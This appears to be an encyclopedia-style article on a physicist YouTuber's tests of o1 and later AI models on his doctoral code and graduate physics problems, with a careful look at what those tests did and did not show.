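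In the same post, he said education had been the theme of all his years on YouTube and that he wanted to put more effort into it. He hoped to make the world "a little safer and smarter" and to be the kind of teacher some people felt they had never had. He also promised new videos once his workload eased and said he would never give up YouTube entirely.

The latest record of the channel is from May 14, 2026, when the statistics site RealtimeSubCount.com listed a short comedy video about physics book authors as his newest. It had 485 likes and 10,391 views, a view count that would have ranked it 25th among his videos a year earlier, ahead of most of his AI tests. The site does not give the upload date, so he may have posted it before 2026. The channel description still listed BAERI as his workplace, but he had not changed the wording since 2025.

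## How he tested AI models on physics, and what the tests show

When Kabasares asked o1 to rebuild his doctoral code, he already had a working program, had published the masses it produced, and knew where the difficulties lay. Few people who try out a new AI model have such good material for a test. But by all accounts he stopped well short of fully comparing the new program with the old one.

### Rebuilding the code with o1

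OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12, 2024. Both models reason before answering, so they can abandon a step that fails. This helps with long programs, where an early mistake breaks everything that depends on it. OpenAI's most impressive scores came from the full o1, which the public couldn't use yet, so Kabasares was testing a weaker model. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* places the full o1 in the 89th percentile on Codeforces programming contests and o1-preview in the 62nd.

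According to the title of his video, as Let's Play Index lists it, the two models "Wrote My PhD Code in 1 Hour*", which took him about a year. Most other details of the test come from two secondhand accounts. An undated post from Astana Hub, a technology park in Kazakhstan, reports that the work took six prompts and 60 minutes, compared with about ten months for Kabasares. The post attributes its facts to conversations between him and unnamed reporters. The other account is *GPT o1*, a sales page from AIML API, which sells access to AI models. According to this page, the model received the methods section of a research paper and no example code. This was presumably the 2022 paper on NGC 1380 and NGC 6861, which describes his program.

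According to both accounts, the new program ran on synthetic data, artificial observations that the model had generated. Astana Hub adds that Kabasares had asked for this data and gave its use as a reason the work went so fast. His doctoral program had to handle real observations.

He also cautioned that the program would need more input data before it could do its real job, and that other software would have to process some of that data. This is consistent with the original, which needs a finished data cube and a model of the galaxy's stars before it can start. He considered the code a base to improve on. The asterisk after "Hour" in his title probably refers to some or all of these reservations, although neither account explains it.

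### What would show that the code was right

A program that runs can still give a wrong mass. Four checks, each harder to pass than the one before, would have shown how good the new code was:

| Check | What it can expose | September 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | Broken or missing code | Passed |
| It recovers a mass planted in synthetic data | A fit that goes astray | No result in either account |
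| It finds about 147 million solar masses in the real data cube of NGC 1380 | Wrong physics, wrong units, trouble with real noise | Not attempted, on either account |
| It reproduces the range of 102 to 204 million when the starlight model changes | Overconfidence about dust and stars | Not attempted, on either account |

Planting a mass and recovering it sounds convincing, but it has a weakness when the same program both makes the data and fits them. Suppose o1 had confused the speed of a circular orbit with escape velocity, the speed at which an object leaves for good. The black hole's contribution to the gas's speed would then be

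v² = 2GM/r instead of v² = GM/r

Given a simulated black hole of 147 million solar masses, the program generates gas that moves too fast near the center. It then fits that gas with the same wrong formula and gets back exactly 147 million. Real gas follows the correct formula, so in the real galaxy the program would need only half the mass to explain the same speeds, and would report about 74 million.

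Unlike real gas, synthetic gas also behaves exactly as the model assumes unless someone adds complications. Even the best fit to the real gas in NGC 1380 left mismatches well beyond the noise.

Kabasares could have avoided the shared-error problem without telescope data by giving his old program and the new one the same black hole, stars and disk, then subtracting one artificial data cube from the other. Any difference larger than rounding error would have pointed to a mistake in one of the programs, or at least to a choice that the paper had left open. He may have done something like this off camera, but neither account mentions it.

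Developers of scientific software now do this kind of comparison with AI-written code. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes HelixForge, a rewrite of a tool that generates synthetic genetic data. Its developers compared it with the established program, BamSurgeon, for accuracy as well as speed. HelixForge ran almost 60 times faster, and its average error in the frequency of planted mutations was 0.034, compared with 0.076 for BamSurgeon.

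A program that found 147 million solar masses in the real data cube would still not have reproduced the whole measurement. With only one model of the starlight, it would leave out nearly all of the 40% uncertainty, making the mass seem far more certain than it is. A language model might suggest alternative models if someone asked, but an hour spent getting code to run does not test that.

### What the model had to start with

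Kabasares and colleagues had put their paper online in June 2022, more than two years before the test, so its text may have been in o1's training data. That text would have helped the model less than code would, because Kabasares gave it the paper's methods section anyway. Astronomers share programs for modeling rotating gas, and a model that had learned from enough of them would need the methods section mainly to determine which pieces to combine.

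Some evidence suggests that o1-preview didn't depend entirely on having many examples. In *ChatGPT o1-preview can code Stan*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Bob (2024) reported that the model was far better than earlier versions of ChatGPT at writing Stan, a specialized language for statistical models. He pointed out that the web has relatively little about Stan compared with Python, the language of Kabasares's program. This makes pure copying a less likely explanation for the astronomy code too, but doesn't rule it out.

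In a later experiment, the theoretical physicist Alex Lupsasca gave OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 a problem from one of his own papers, which the model could not have memorized because the paper came out after its training data ended. Its first response was that the problem had no answer. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, suggested starting with an easier textbook problem of the same kind. After solving that one, the model reproduced Lupsasca's full result in eleven minutes, according to Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter about AI. The model still had human help, because choosing the right warm-up problem takes someone who knows roughly where to look for the solution.

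The finished methods section gave o1 similar help. A methods section records the choices that worked and leaves out most of the failed attempts. This one specified splitting each pixel into a three-by-three grid, so o1 didn't have to discover that this was necessary. Kabasares had help too, because he adapted his program from one that his co-authors had used. But he had to learn the method and make the program work on real galaxies, which o1's hour did not involve, and much of his ten months may have gone into that.

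So the test supports a narrower claim than the one in the title. With a good written description, o1 could produce a working first version of specialized scientific software in about an hour. That was still remarkable in September 2024, and it would have saved a graduate student a lot of time.

### How "Alex" lost the caveats

AIML API's sales page tells the same story, including the ten months, the hour and the astrophysics, about "Alex", a frustrated PhD student who is still struggling with his code when he discovers o1. But Kabasares had finished his doctorate fifteen months before o1 existed, and his program already worked.

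The student had already solved the problem, which he described to o1 in his own words. Saying that his code was broken makes the test look much stronger, because it implies that o1 solved a problem he couldn't.

The page presents the synthetic data as a feature. It says Alex's code had to be precise because it handled data from advanced telescopes, but the program it describes as a success had never received any telescope data. It says parts needed "additional fine-tuning" but that the model did the core of the work "effortlessly and accurately", and nothing on the page supports "accurately". The page also omits Kabasares's warning that the code needs more inputs and other software.

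Astana Hub kept the warning but overreached in the other direction, ending its post with the claim that the episode proves AI cannot replace a real specialist. The test never got as far as real data, so it can't prove that either.

### Problems from Jackson

At about the same time, Kabasares gave o1-preview graduate physics problems in two videos. AIML API describes what is almost certainly the same test, without naming him, and reports that o1-preview solved three complex problems from John David Jackson's *Classical Electrodynamics* within minutes. Jackson's book is the standard graduate text on electricity and magnetism, and its problems are known for being hard. AIML API also claims that students can need up to two weeks for such work, but that sounds more like the time allowed for a problem set than the time students spend working on it.

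Textbook problems are easier to mark than research code. One of Jackson's early ones shows how. A sphere of radius a has a total charge Q, spread so that its density grows as the nth power of the distance r from the center. The electric field inside is

E = Q rⁿ⁺¹ / (4πε₀ aⁿ⁺³)

where ε₀ is a constant of nature. One can test this without knowing the solution. If n is zero, the charge is uniform, and the formula reduces to the familiar field that grows in proportion to r. If n is very large, nearly all the charge sits at the surface and the field inside vanishes, as it does in a metal sphere. A formula that fails either test is wrong, and a physicist can tell within a minute.

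Passing both tests does not prove that the derivation is sound. Many of Jackson's problems state the result and ask the student to prove it, so a model can reach the right result despite a gap in its derivation, and someone has to read each line to find it. AIML API gives neither the problem numbers nor the method of checking. Kabasares did post a video about fact-checking o1-preview on graduate-level astronomy problems, so he evidently took checking seriously.

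The problems are also old, and so are published solutions to them. Kasper van Wijk, then at the Colorado School of Mines, gave away a booklet of solutions, *Answers To a Selection of Problems from Classical Electrodynamics* (1996), and expressly allowed free copying. The charged spheres problem is among the first. If a model was trained on a large part of the web, its training data could easily have included worked answers to Jackson's problems many times. This objection is more serious here than in the code test, because a memorized solution would answer the whole question.

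For teachers, it hardly matters whether a model's answer comes from memorization or reasoning, since the student's homework looks the same. Take-home work from Jackson now needs an explicit rule on AI use. UC Santa Cruz's *Physics 214 Supplemental problems Winter 2026* (2026) allows students to use the book, the class materials and a second textbook on a make-up assignment. It forbids collaboration with anyone else, including ChatGPT.

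### Later models and the deleted videos

Kabasares ran the same kind of test on other models. He tried DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on graduate electrodynamics, then compared it with o1-pro, o3-mini and a version of Google's Gemini on astrophysics problems. He also asked o1-preview to write a Python prototype of old astronomy software in a single attempt. According to one video's title, an experimental Gemini model did about ten weeks of quantum mechanics research in about ten minutes. That comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one between an hour and a year, because a researcher's ten weeks include working out what to do.

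Some of the later tests were better protected against memorization. For a livestream he prepared what he called a "disguised" Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and o1 solved it. A disguise can be as simple as new letters. For example, a student might meet

y″ + (a − bx²)y = 0

as a bare exercise in calculus. It is the Schrödinger equation for a particle on a spring, with the physical constants hidden in a and b. Anyone who recognizes it knows at once that solutions which die away at large distances exist only when a is an odd multiple of √b. The disguise defeats a search for matching text, but not a model that has learned the structure. Recognizing an old equation in new clothes is a large part of what physics courses try to teach, so success here is worth more than another textbook answer.

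He also discussed how o1-pro did on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. The contest took place that December, in the same week OpenAI released o1-pro, so the model could not have trained on its problems.

He also tested research agents by having the deep research tools of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity write about his own PhD topic. His expertise was useful here because a fluent summary of black hole measurements can contain a wrong mass or a misread paper that most readers would miss. In his video titles, he called OpenAI's tool "actually good" and put an ellipsis in place of a verdict on Google's. He later asked whether Manus, an agent that carries out longer tasks by itself, could be a PhD-level assistant.

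The videos can't be used to calculate a success rate, because there was no fixed set of problems and the titles rarely show how many attempts a model had or how much Kabasares helped it. He also announced in one title that he was deleting several of his mathematics and physics tests that day, and in another he promised a follow-up. Neither title gives a reason, and he did not return to the subject in his channel posts from spring to autumn 2025. He may have found mistakes in his marking, or he may have thought the videos were poor. The reason matters when counting successes, because deleting failures and deleting wrongly marked successes would bias the remaining videos in opposite directions.

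### What other researchers found in 2024

Other scientists who tried o1-preview that autumn also compared it to a student, though they disagreed about how good a student it was. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024) collected researchers' experiences within about five weeks of the release for *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*. Most of the researchers rated the model at the level of a master's or PhD student. They found that it made them more productive, but its ideas were only modestly original. The study draws on many more people than one YouTube channel can, but the team called it quick and initial, and it reports users' judgments rather than scores on problems with known answers.

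Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, was less positive. He found that o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution with a lot of hints, but that it made some serious mistakes and did not come up with the key ideas itself. He compared working with it to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", in a comment that Willison (2024) copied to his blog three days after the release. Tao still considered o1 an improvement on earlier models.

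Tao's verdict is compatible with what Kabasares saw in his hour with the model. Tao wanted the model to find the idea that makes a proof work, whereas Kabasares supplied the ideas in the methods section and asked for everything else. A student who is poor at the first task can be very useful at the second. The Los Alamos ratings, which were higher for productivity than for originality, suggest the same division.

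### AI in physics by 2026

By 2026, physicists were using AI for complete research projects. In *Vibe physics* (2026), the physics professor Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle theory entirely by text, without touching a file. The project took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. He chose the kind of project he would give a second-year graduate student, with established methods and a clear endpoint, partly because he can check such work and see where it goes wrong. Kabasares could also check the AI's work in 2024, but Schwartz did so through to a finished paper.

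The limit Tao described has also moved. In February 2026, a group including Lupsasca and the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger announced a result about gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (Harvard Society of Fellows, 2026) recounts that the question had stumped the group, and that an advanced version of ChatGPT solved it after 12 hours of processing. Nobody had a finished method to give the model. In black hole physics, Chi-kwan Chan's team at the University of Arizona has AI agents propose thousands of simulation algorithms and test each one rigorously. The team has found some that could make simulations orders of magnitude faster.
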